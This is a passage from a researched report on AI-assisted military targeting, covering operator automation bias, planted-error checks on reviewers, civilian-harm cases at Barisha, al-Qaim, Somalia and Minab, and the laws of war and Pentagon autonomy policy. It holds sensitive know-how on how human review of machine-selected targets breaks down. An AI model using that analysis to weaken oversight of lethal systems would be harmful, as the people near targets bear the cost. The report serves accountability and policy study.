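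The same formula can make algorithm aversion look like good performance. An operator who distrusts the detector might accept only half the real targets and 2% of the false alarms. About 8% of their approvals would then be wrong, compared with the 19% above, but they would have rejected about 22 real targets. A force therefore has to measure both how often operators accept false alarms and how often they reject real targets.

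Improving the detector can reduce wrong approvals more than improving the operator. If the detector found the same 45 targets with only 5 false alarms, a careless operator who accepted 40% of the false alarms would approve 2 of them, and about 4% of approvals would be wrong. With the original detector, an operator would have to reject 98% of the false alarms to match that error rate. A detector that good also makes it tempting to treat the human check as a formality, although nobody is likely to catch the few errors that remain.

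### Why a second look at the same picture may not help

It is natural to expect two checks to multiply. If the machine wrongly marks 1% of non-targets and a person wrongly accepts 10%, it seems that only 0.1% should pass both, or about 10 of the 9,950 non-targets in the example. This is correct only if the person's errors are independent of the machine's. The accurate version is:

False alarms approved = non-targets × share the machine marks × share of those marked that the person accepts

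The last term describes how well the operator judges the objects that the detector wrongly marked as launchers. These objects are harder to judge than ordinary trucks and sheds because they look like launchers from above. Examples include a crane parked at an odd angle and a long pipe on a truck bed. An operator who would mistake 10% of ordinary objects for launchers might mistake 40% of these, so 40 of every 100 false alarms would get through instead of 10.

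Operators can miss the machine's errors without any automation bias. An operator could ignore the machine's label, study the image carefully, and still approve a crane as a target because it looks like a launcher. Concentrating harder or taking five minutes instead of one won't help much if the image lacks the detail needed to tell the two apart. A good decoy is the extreme case, since the enemy built it to fool anyone who looks.

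Automation bias makes the operator's errors even less independent of the machine's, because the machine's label influences how the operator sees the picture. A second reviewer who sees the first reviewer's approval is influenced in the same way.

To catch errors that the machine can't, the operator usually needs information that the machine didn't use. A heat sensor might show that an object the machine labeled a launcher has a cold engine and hasn't moved for weeks. Earlier video might show workers using it to unload a ship. An intercepted radio message or a report from someone on the ground could also help, as long as it isn't based on the machine's detection.

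Sometimes the information the machine lacks is elsewhere in the same image. Kneusel and Mozer (2016), in *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, trained a neural network to find McDonald's restaurants in satellite images. The network processed one small patch at a time, which probably made it better than people at recognizing roofs and parking lots. But people could see that a building stood on a major road, where such restaurants tend to be. On a standard measure of the ability to distinguish targets from everything else, people alone scored 1.90 and the network scored about 2.0 to 2.2, depending on its threshold. People who saw the network's results marked on the image scored 2.49 to 2.70. A Maven operator may likewise see the factory gate outside the detector's tile, but only if the screen shows more than a close-up of the truck.

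### Showing how sure the machine is

Kneusel and Mozer tested soft highlighting, which replaces the usual boxes with a tint that is stronger where the network is more confident. Weak matches still get a faint tint, so an operator might notice a launcher that scored 0.48, which would get no box if the threshold were 0.5.

People recruited online saw examples of the restaurants from above, then looked for one in black-and-white images. In one experiment, 90 people could keep clicking until they found the restaurant or gave up. They found 71% of the restaurants with tinting, 63% with boxes and 44% with no highlighting. Tinting also worked better than boxes for restaurants that the network had scored below 0.5, which got no box.

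In another experiment, 90 people could give only one answer and got no feedback until they had submitted it. With tinting, they found 34% of the restaurants, compared with 29% with boxes and 18% unaided. Both kinds of highlighting also made people more likely to pick out a "restaurant" in an image that had none. When the researchers combined hits and false alarms for each person, tinting had only a small, marginally significant advantage over boxes.

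So tinting helps people find more targets, but there is little evidence that it helps them reject false ones, which is the more pressing need in an approval queue. In the first of these experiments, people also took longer to give up on images that contained no restaurant, at 11.3 seconds with tinting and 9.6 with boxes. The participants were novices at reading satellite images, and Kneusel and Mozer say that the benefit for experts is an open question. The images resemble those in military work, but nobody in the experiments was choosing military targets.

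Displaying a numerical confidence score is another way to convey uncertainty. Kneusel and Mozer cite medical studies in which readers judged images better when they could check how suspicious the software found a particular spot than when they saw ordinary marks. The cadets' response to an adviser's testing record suggests that officers would use such information. The score would help only if it were calibrated for the place where the force was using the detector. If detections with a score of 0.9 were right only 4% of the time, displaying the score would be worse than displaying none.

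Explanations of why the machine marked something have a mixed record. Ziadeh and Knoche report that in some studies, showing people evidence against a recommendation made them consider it longer, while in others it only added to their workload. They also describe customization bias, in which people trust a system too much because they have adjusted it and feel that its output reflects their own knowledge. Letting commanders set the weights in Maven's weapon rankings could cause this bias, though no public study has tested it there.

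### Judging before seeing the answer

An operator who decides what an object is before seeing the machine's label makes at least one judgment without the machine's influence. Kneusel and Mozer describe a 2004 medical study that offers some support for this approach. Computer marks had little effect on radiologists who had already interpreted an image. When the marks appeared together with the image, the radiologists performed worse, mainly because they missed more of the tumors that the computer hadn't marked.

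Operators who stick to their first answer whatever the machine shows them avoid its errors but also lose its help. Judging first also doesn't guarantee that people will stick to a good answer. In the robot experiments, participants made their own identifications before the robot spoke, but its random feedback still made them less accurate. Kahn and colleagues' participants also answered first. Both studies used simulated military tasks, but neither compared judging first with seeing the machine's answer first, so they don't show how much judging first helped.

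In targeting, the larger obstacle is time, because an operator who has to search the whole image before seeing any marks gains almost nothing from the detector's speed. A faster method would be to show the operator where the detector found something but hide its label and score until the operator has named the object. The operator's judgment wouldn't be fully independent, since the mark itself would show that the detector had found something, but asking the operator to identify an object is a more open question than asking whether it is a launcher.

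Keeping a reference picture on the screen could serve a similar purpose. In Warden and colleagues' experiment, people were most accurate with the picture when the cue was wrong. A targeting system could show a confirmed launcher from the same angle beside the candidate, along with the civilian vehicles most often confused with it. The experiment suggests this would be slow, and no public research has tested it on targeting staff.

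### Planting errors to find

Real weapons are rare targets for airport screeners, so screening software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and immediately tells screeners when they miss one. This makes weapons seem less rare, keeps screeners alert, and gives managers a record of what each screener misses.

To show whether an operator who keeps clicking "accept" is looking at the candidates, a targeting queue would need planted false alarms, such as trucks known to be harmless that a detector had once labeled as launchers. Twenty would be enough. If a supervisor treats anyone who accepts more than four of them as careless, the test will pass about 95% of operators who accept 10% of false alarms and flag about 95% of those who accept 40%. With only five planted items, an operator who accepts 40% has about an 8% chance of rejecting all five.

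Planting real targets would be useful too, because it would reveal operators who reject too many valid targets. A planted candidate must never reach anyone who can fire at it, so the software would have to remove it immediately after the operator's decision. Planted items also have to be as convincing as the detector's real mistakes, or operators will learn to recognize the tests. There is no public evidence that any military has tried this with live target selection.

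### A second source and a lighter load

Requiring a second source for every approval directly addresses the problem of shared errors. Suppose the careless operator from the earlier table has approved 43 real targets and 40 false alarms, and each now needs support from radio intercepts. If the intercepts support 90% of the real targets and, by coincidence, 10% of the false alarms, about 38 real targets and 4 false alarms remain. The share of wrong approvals falls from 48% to about 9%, compared with 19% for an operator who accepts only 10% of the false alarms but has no second source. The rule also rejects about four real targets.

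The whole gain depends on the intercepts being independent of the image. If the "second source" is a report that repeats the detector's label, it will support all 40 false alarms. Even a real intercept can mislead if an analyst who has already seen the label interprets an ambiguous message to fit it. The arithmetic is a good argument for the rule, but no public experiment measures how well it works with military staff.

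The evidence for workload limits is less direct. According to Ziadeh and Knoche, overloaded people sometimes defer to the machine to save effort and sometimes stop using it, and researchers don't yet know what determines which they do. European airport rules normally limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous viewing. A targeting cell could rotate its staff in the same way, or cap the number of candidates each person reviews per hour so that each candidate gets the few minutes of review that high targeting rates tend to prevent.

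Software could also help people divide their attention. Deza, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Allocation Aid for Visual Search*, tracked the eyes of 18 people as they looked for a person in simulated aerial images and decided whether that person was armed. The aid estimated from their eye movements whether they had seen enough, then prompted them to keep exploring or move on. The average time per image fell from 2.9 to 1.9 seconds, with no significant change in accuracy.

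This is one of the few remedies that researchers have tested on a task close to military surveillance, and one of the researchers worked for the US Army. But half of the images contained a person, and no detector marked candidates. Deza and colleagues suggest that the same method could warn people who cut their search short because of a computer's marks, or send doubtful images to a second observer. They didn't test either idea, and their experiment rewarded speed.

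A cap on workload is simple to enforce, but it requires either more reviewers or accepting more missed targets. If the detector produces 145 candidates an hour and each takes two minutes to review, the cell needs five people doing nothing else. A commander who has only two could raise the threshold so that the detector marks about 45 candidates, but in the earlier example that means missing 15 real targets instead of 5.

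## What is known from actual strikes

An investigator who wanted to blame machine detection for a wrongful strike would have to show that a model marked the target, that attacking it was a mistake, and that the mark contributed to the decision. The public evidence doesn't establish all three for any of the best-known American cases. Armed forces rarely disclose which strikes used AI, so most accounts come from survivors, journalists and anonymous officials.

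### A vehicle near Barisha

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 meters away, two friends were driving a 35-year-old farm laborer named Barakat home from an olive press. Most American surveillance was pointed at the compound, according to *Maven's dawn*, an article by Shabibi (2026) for the monitoring group Airwars. A Maven model detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed both friends, blew off Barakat's right arm and partly disabled his left hand.

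Barakat described the attack to NPR, but the US military rejected his claim of harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR investigated, and never released the results. Maven's part in the raid became public only in 2026, in Manson's book, so the evidence for it comes from one reporter's sources.

If Barakat's account is true, the model correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was treating the people inside as a threat, which the detection alone couldn't justify. Still, without the detection, the men would probably have driven past unseen. A detector that finds more vehicles protects soldiers when those vehicles carry fighters, but it puts more civilians at risk when they carry farm workers and nobody finds out in time.

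### A student beside a parked car

The clearest official confirmation of machine detection concerns the night of February 2–3, 2024, when American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack killed three US troops at a base in Jordan. Later that month Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command (Centcom), told Bloomberg, "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats." Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, calls this the US military's first such public statement about individual strikes. It is not clear from the statement how many of the targets were first detected by machine.

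One strike that night hit a parked car in al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border, and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student standing a few meters away. According to The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026), the military accepted in a late 2024 report that two civilian deaths were "more likely than not," then confirmed one in a July 2025 report. Al-Rawi's family received a two-line letter of condolence that didn't explain the strike.

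When the reporters asked about AI, Centcom first replied that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process." It then said it had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described. Both statements could be true, because investigators who never looked for AI would find no indication of it. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and says none has examined the technology used to choose the target.

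Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, told The Independent that Centcom's answer implies it isn't keeping records of its targeting assessments. She may be right, though the records could exist somewhere the spokesperson couldn't search. Either way, al-Rawi's family can't find out whether a model marked the car.

Even if an automated system did detect the car, the detection may have been correct. Centcom said it found no errors in the analysts' vetting or in the estimate of collateral damage, which suggests it still regards the car as a valid target. Al-Rawi had stepped outside after hearing noise overhead, and the missile hit within seconds, so an image taken a minute earlier might not have shown him. The acknowledged mistake was killing a bystander, and nothing made public connects that mistake to how the military found the car.

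### Somalia before and after Maven

A single strike can't show whether machine detection makes civilian deaths more or less common. Shabibi tried to answer that question for Somalia in an analysis that The Intercept also published as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. According to Manson, Maven reached Somalia's Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in the country since 2007, so Shabibi could compare the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the analysis, gives the counts. The deaths per 100 strikes and the last column are calculated from those counts.

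| Measure | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times as many |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times as many |
| Minimum deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 | up by about a third |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | up by at least two-fifths |

If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect the increase in strikes, and about 19 reflect a higher average toll per strike.

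The higher rate of civilian harm per strike is the better measure of whether targeting became less careful, but the numbers are small. About 9 of the 64 earlier strikes and at least 31 of the 153 later ones reportedly harmed civilians. If the underlying rate had not changed, chance could produce a gap that wide about one time in four.

In the spring of 2017, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities." Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened that standard and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also made more use of private contractors. Bot Mutiny reports that Shabibi's article lists all of these changes as other possible causes.

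Strikes were already rising that spring, about eight months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes some months under the looser rules. A better test would compare those months with the two years after December 2017. If the toll per strike had already risen before Maven arrived, the looser rules would be the more likely cause. But the period is short and might contain too few strikes for a clear result.

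Research on other campaigns also makes the rules a plausible cause. An investigation backed by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism examined 884 air operations and linked the civilian toll to the rules on who may authorize strikes and how much civilian harm commanders may accept, according to Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*. This doesn't rule out a separate effect from Maven.

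It's also unclear how much the forces in Somalia used the software. According to Kraus in Lawfare, a national security law publication, the first special operators to use it there soon disconnected it, though they later found the models helpful on occasion. Maven therefore probably influenced few strikes, for better or worse, during at least part of the "after" period.

The tempo of strikes is harder to interpret, because Maven was meant to increase it. Adjusting for the number of strikes is correct if the looser rules alone produced the additional ones, but if Maven produced some of them, the adjustment would hide part of its effect. Shabibi can't tell which happened without knowing which strikes began with a detection, and he calls establishing AI's role in a large enough sample "nigh impossible."

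The death counts depend on which reports Airwars accepts. In 2020, Airwars estimated that American actions in Somalia had killed between 71 and 139 civilians since 2007, out of 284 deaths that local sources alleged. The new analysis has a minimum of 104 for just four of those years, so Airwars has probably changed its inclusion rules or found more evidence. The comparison between the two periods can still be valid if Airwars applied the same rules to both. But part of the rise could come from journalists and residents reporting strikes more thoroughly after 2017.

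US Africa Command, which oversees operations in Somalia, has acknowledged far fewer deaths. It had admitted two by February 2020, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020). By June 2026 it had confirmed six, according to Al Jazeera's *What Happened in Jamame?*, an Arabic report that cites the Guardian. Six deaths over nearly two decades are too few to show a trend, so the official figures can't be used to test the Airwars comparison.

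Bot Mutiny notes that the article includes no reply from the Pentagon. The Somalia figures don't support a Palantir spokesperson's claim that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war." For total deaths to stay at 25 while strikes rose to 153, the number of deaths per strike would have had to fall by almost 60%, but it rose. Maven might still have prevented a larger rise under the looser rules, but nobody has offered evidence that it did.

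### The school at Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war in Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the town of Minab. The exact death toll is uncertain. Livingstone, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026, first reported by Bloomberg) gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. In Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, an Iranian-American journalist objected that nobody outside the Iranian government had confirmed any total.

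Investigators have a clearer idea of why the missiles hit the building. It once stood inside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2017. By 2018, satellite images showed painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. But Centcom officers created the target coordinates from outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, people briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times (2026). A Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also traced the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list.

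The Los Angeles Times reports that an American analyst detected modifications to the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting.

None of these accounts describes a vision model marking the school. The school seems to have entered the process as an old database record, not as a candidate target. Even if every American detector had worked perfectly, the error would still have occurred unless someone had used one to recheck the site.

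Officials from the Pentagon's internal inquiry, speaking anonymously, said staff entered the site into the Maven Smart System with its old classification, along with other potential targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Work on target lists took minutes instead of hours. The officials said some Centcom personnel relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, which, if true, was automation bias.

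Palantir replied that it is "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function had already caught some anomalies. Software could therefore have looked for this kind of error, though this doesn't mean that Maven malfunctioned in February.

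A CNN report from July complicates this account. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays three sources' claim that officials, for the sake of "expediency," ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, even though the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts. If that platform was Maven, staff can't have been let down by a lack of warnings. Both accounts can be true if the alerts were in another program, or if the officials who dismissed them weren't the staff who relied on Maven.

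Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites unnamed sources who said people were at fault. The evidence about the data supports them, since people left the record uncorrected and approved the strike. Human reviewers also had limited means of catching the error. Semafor points out that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current satellite photos with older ones.

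Staff whose job was to look for civilians might have made that comparison, but officials told the Los Angeles Times that the Pentagon had cut Centcom's civilian harm team from ten people to one, and that no member of the team reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine, though they weren't mandatory. It's uncertain whether one would have raised doubts about this building.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the formal investigation in March and said a general from outside Centcom would lead it. By September 21, 2026, the Pentagon had not released a report or published any finding about Maven's role, although officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for months. A Pentagon spokesperson said only that the incident remained under investigation. Claims that the inquiry "found" overreliance on AI therefore rest on officials' descriptions of it.

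A UN fact-finding mission reported that month that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime at Minab by launching an indiscriminate attack, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission also said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that a White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, which received the report, as having "accomplished nothing for human rights." She didn't address how officers had chosen the school.

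### Whether better detection spares civilians

Minab is also one of the better arguments for using more machine vision. A model that compared new satellite images with old ones could have flagged the wall and the soccer pitch for an analyst years before the war. That would have given someone a reason to check the building, though it wouldn't have identified it as a school with certainty.

The broader case for this use of AI comes from studies of past mistakes. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) analyzes thousands of incidents from Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen to find out why strikes harmed civilians. In one, a pilot wrongly matched information about a threat to a location where there were civilians and friendly forces, and attacked that location. Software that showed the threat at its correct location on a map might have prevented the attack without detecting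 anything new.

How much detection helps depends on the type of mistake. At al-Qaim, a model that detected people in live video could have warned the crew that someone was walking toward the car, which could have helped if they still had time to divert the missile. But a detector can't establish who someone is, so it would have been little help in Kabul in August 2021, when the US misidentified its target and killed ten civilians in a drone strike.

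Striking a target where he is easiest to find can increase the danger to others. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official who worked on civilian protection, told the investigation described by Axadle that forces may find it easier to locate a target at home at night, when children and other relatives can also be there. A detector that confirms the man is present helps identify the target, but it does not reduce the danger to his family unless someone also looks for them.

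Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, argues in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that errors accumulate when militaries link several AI systems together. If four linked steps were each right 90% of the time, and their errors were independent, all four would be right only about 66% of the time. A person can improve on that by checking the result of each step, but may not know which step to doubt if they see only the final recommendation.

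Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems are often cited in this dispute, although both draw on many kinds of data and neither is mainly a vision system. Airwars reports that Gospel used machine learning to produce potential targets in Gaza so fast that Israeli officers compared it to a "mass assassination factory." Lavender at one stage marked 37,000 people as potential targets because of apparent links to Hamas. One Israeli intelligence source said he spent 20 seconds on each target and had no added value beyond "being a stamp of approval." The Israeli army argues that such systems make its attacks more precise. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* argues that faster warfare has also increased the pace of civilian deaths, though it doesn't treat AI as the only cause. The 20-second account is unusually direct testimony about a human check, but it comes from one anonymous person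 and can't be used to estimate how often Maven's users do the same.

Some commentators think the argument about AI distracts from a worse problem. According to an article on Minab in Lawfare, the Pentagon's deeply flawed process for selecting targets is to blame, and the military already has the tools to use AI responsibly and reduce civilian harm. That explanation fits the evidence from Minab better than the claim that software chose a school by itself. But Maven is now part of the process, so a review that leaves out how staff used it would miss part of what needs fixing.

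### The records that would test it

The military could investigate much of this if it kept a log of every strike. The log would need to record whether a detector marked the object, the model and threshold used, the label and confidence score, what other evidence staff checked, and who approved the attack. Investigators would later add whether staff had identified the object correctly and whether the strike harmed civilians. With such a log, Centcom could have answered the question about al-Rawi's death in minutes.

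According to Airwars, Whitworth said in 2025 that NGA had created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. If that disclosure stayed attached to a target until the strike was assessed, investigators could at least tell which targets began with an automated detection.

The military's log would also have to include the targets people rejected and their reasons. If a model detects children beside a truck and the officer cancels the strike, the lives saved don't appear in casualty counts. Supporters of machine detection could prove their best cases only with those records, which would also show whether the same models led staff to targets they would otherwise have missed, as at Barisha.

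Comparing harm rates requires data from many strikes. Suppose 20% of strikes without machine detection harm civilians, and detection cuts that to 10%. Researchers would need about 200 strikes of each kind to have an 80% chance of confirming the difference by the usual statistical standard. Somalia had 64 strikes before Maven and 153 after it, too few even for an effect that large. The thousands of strikes in Iran would be enough if the military had kept the records and investigated the results.

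The strikes being compared would also need to be similar. Staff may use detection mainly for moving vehicles and old files mainly for buildings, so a simple comparison would confuse the effect of the software with the effect of the target type. The fairest test would be to introduce the software in some units a few months before others, with all of them under the same rules of engagement. An inspector general could examine those records without publishing anything that would help an enemy hide.

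## What law and military policy require

The laws of war apply to a strike no matter what software found the target. The Pentagon has added rules for weapons that select their own targets, and governments at the UN are trying to agree on more. Software like Maven, which needs an officer to approve each target, mostly falls outside these additional rules.

### Duties that apply to every attack

The main treaty on targeting is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 48 sets out the principle of distinction, which requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 prohibits attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks, such as those not directed at a specific military objective. The detector in the earlier example marked about 100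 harmless objects along with 45 real targets. A force that attacked everything it marked would hit about two harmless objects for every real target, and could hardly claim to be following the principle of distinction.

Article 51 also contains the rule of proportionality, which restricts attacks even on lawful targets. Forces may not attack if they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage" they anticipate. A detection system can give the same label and confidence score to a launcher in an empty field and one beside a crowded bus stop, but attacking the second could be unlawful. The treaty gives no formula for comparing harm with advantage, so even a perfect count of the people in the image wouldn't settle whether an attack is proportionate.

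Under Article 57, on precautions, the people planning an attack or ordering it must take every feasible step to check that the target is a military objective. They must also choose weapons and tactics that minimize harm to civilians, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive. The listed criteria for ranking weapons in Stanley's demonstration did not include civilian harm, so an officer who accepts the top option without considering that harm may be neglecting a legal duty.

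### What it takes to verify a target

In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, divides the duty to verify into four tasks. An attacker has to gather information about the possible target, assess how reliable that information is, decide whether the target is legally a military objective, and confirm that the target is the object the weapon will hit. Sari calls the last task individuation. Rocket launchers are military objectives by nature, but that doesn't establish whether the object a sensor has detected is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

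The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, though its own rules on this point are similar. Sari notes that the Pentagon's Law of War Manual lists reviewing the accuracy and reliability of information as the first feasible precaution. The manual also calls for confirming that the object of attack is the intended target.

Under selection by approval, people can complete all four tasks before anyone fires, but they may not. Suppose an officer approves a card that shows only "rocket launcher," a coordinate and a confidence score of 0.9. If the officer doesn't know that detections with this score are right only 4% of the time in this province, nobody has properly assessed the information. If the card is 20 minutes old and nobody has looked again, nobody has confirmed that the launcher is still there.

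An officer who checks carefully and is still wrong hasn't necessarily broken the law. Sari cites the appeals judgment in the case of Radovan Karadžić, the wartime Bosnian Serb leader, in which the judges asked what an attacker could reasonably have believed about the specific object, given the information available. A good decoy, or a crane that looks like a launcher from above, could fool a reasonable officer. The mistake would be harder to excuse if a heat-sensor view showing a cold engine was easily available and the officer never opened it.

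### How much checking is feasible

States commonly take "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. A commander can therefore cite a lack of time as a reason for checking less. If a detector produces 145 candidates an hour and two people split the review, each candidate gets about 50 seconds, and the commander might argue that a longer check was not feasible.

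The duty applies to each attack, and nobody has to attack every candidate within the hour. If each check takes two minutes, the two reviewers could check 60 candidates in that time and leave 85 waiting. The commander chose to go through the whole queue, which the software had made longer.

Pressure from the enemy may justify a shorter check. A 50-second check might be lawful for a launcher that is about to fire, because people could die while the operator waits for another source, but unlawful for a warehouse.

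Better technology can also make more checking feasible. If software can compare a target's file with recent satellite images in seconds, staff will struggle to justify skipping the comparison. Such a check might have exposed the outdated record behind the Minab strike. But Article 57 doesn't specify how many reviewers a force must have. This is a weakness because a commander can keep the staff small and then present the shortage of time as unavoidable.

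### When the weapon makes the choice

If a weapon chooses its own target, nobody can finish verifying that target before launch, because it hasn't been selected yet. Sari gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, which circles over an area, compares radar signals with a stored library and dives at a match. People decided beforehand that hostile radars were lawful targets, built the library and set the confidence level required for a match. The weapon gathers the information, assesses the match and selects the radar.

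The SPICE-250, a guided weapon made by the Israeli company Rafael, is closer to the vision systems in this report. In one mode, it learns the characteristics of a type of target before the strike and compares them with what its camera detects. It therefore relies on visible features as substitutes for the legal ones, which is also a problem when a vision model labels a truck.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants people to make every legal judgment themselves. According to Sari, the ICRC treats an attack by an autonomous weapon as beginning when someone activates the weapon, so the user must be satisfied at that point that every strike it could make will be lawful, throughout its area and period of operation. This would be realistic only with strict limits on the targets, the area and the duration.

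In the Lieber Institute article, Sari objects that verification concerns a specific object, which the weapon hasn't found when someone activates it. He argues that if people had to make every legal determination before activation, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, yet the ICRC wants to ban only some of them. He is right that a general forecast isn't the same as checking a particular truck, but the ICRC's limits could make the forecast much more reliable. A user who sends a weapon for ten minutes over a stretch of sea that contains only warships knows far more about its eventual target than one who sends it over a town for a day.

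Sari considers three ways to comply with the law after a weapon is activated. The weapon could return the decision to a person, but he calls this "operationally self-defeating" because it slows the attack. An approval queue already works this way, and the delay matters less when the target isn't moving. The weapon could make the legal judgments itself, although Sari notes wide agreement that current systems can't assess proportionality. Or engineers could program it to break off whenever an attack would require a judgment beyond its abilities, for example if civilians were nearby. For a vision system, this safeguard depends on the detector's recall. If the detector misses a person walking toward a targeted truck, that person won't trigger the safeguard.

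### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. Its central standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive doesn't define a minimum, so the standard is flexible. *Human Responsibility Retained* (Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, Lieber Institute, 2026) gives the example of a defense against incoming drones, which may need less human input during an attack than a loitering munition (a weapon that circles while it looks for a target) in a crowded city.

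The standard also doesn't require anyone to control the weapon by hand. The Congressional Research Service explains that it concerns broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. An officer could exercise that judgment by choosing the area, the time and the type of target before launch. Mako and Al-Thani write that operators must in practice be able to intervene and override the system. That requirement is stronger than the directive's, which also allows for autonomous weapons that nobody can override.

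U.S. Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing and a legal review. Autonomous weapons generally also need approval from senior Pentagon officials before development and again before use in the field. Human supervision alone doesn't remove the need for this approval. An operator-supervised weapon is exempt from it if the weapon protects a staffed base or a crewed vehicle or ship from sudden or massed attacks and selects only objects, not people, as targets. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles unless a sailor stops it can therefore qualify, but a drone that hunts trucks can't, even if an operator can stop it from firing. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt unless they have a mode in which they select targets themselves.

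In May 2026, Mako and Al-Thani still described the 2023 version of the directive as current. The known change in American policy this year was in the unreleased revision of targeting doctrine. Doctrine doesn't cancel the directive, so a weapon that starts attacks while people monitor it would still need senior approval unless it qualified for an exemption.

Mako and Al-Thani are sympathetic to the flexible standard but doubt that it would hold up in a long campaign with many targets. They point to the 20-second checks reported from Israel's use of Lavender, which had a reported error rate of 10%. An army could describe such checks as human judgment under a standard that sets no minimum for that judgment. They recommend minimum review procedures, systems that explain more of their output, and stricter control for the riskiest functions.

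### Software that waits for approval

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and the Maven Smart System, which shows an officer a map and a list of candidate targets, isn't a weapon. Even if the Pentagon treated it as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, it would be exempt from senior review because an officer approves the targets. It could therefore influence thousands of attacks without the review that a new autonomous drone would need.

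The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons leave a similar gap. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts has been drafting rules for the past three years. Its June 2026 draft covered weapons combined with components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by an operator. As Sari explains, the ability to select a target separates these weapons from decision-support tools.

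| Arrangement | Under Directive 3000.09 | Under the UN group's description |
|---|---|---|
| Software lists candidates and an officer approves each attack | Not a weapon in itself | Outside |
| Weapon follows a target that a person selected | Semi-autonomous, usually no senior review | Outside |
| Weapon selects and attacks targets unless a supervisor stops it | Autonomous, senior review unless exempt | Inside |
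| Weapon searches an area and attacks without supervision | Autonomous, senior review | Inside |

The laws of war apply to every row of the table, so the officer in the first row still has to verify the target. But the additional rules on testing, senior approval and human judgment depend on who makes the formal selection, not on how much that person understands. Under these rules, an officer who accepts a candidate every 45 seconds gets less scrutiny than one who spends ten minutes watching an autonomous weapon and can veto its selections.

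The gap may be smaller for systems that can switch between approval and veto. On September 4, before the group adopted its text, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained how to read the description. "What matters is what a system is capable of doing," he said, according to an unofficial United Nations machine transcript. On that reading, a weapon that can select and attack targets by itself falls within the description even if its operators choose to approve every target. A version of Palantir's adaptable software might therefore qualify if it were connected to weapons.

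In den Bosch also explained that a "specific group of targets" chosen by a person means a group that military personnel have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. If they give the weapon only a class of targets, such as every rocket launcher in a valley, and the weapon selects which objects to attack, it is still autonomous. The Pentagon's directive makes nearly the same distinction between a specific group and a general class.

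### Doubts in Congress and a dispute over contracts

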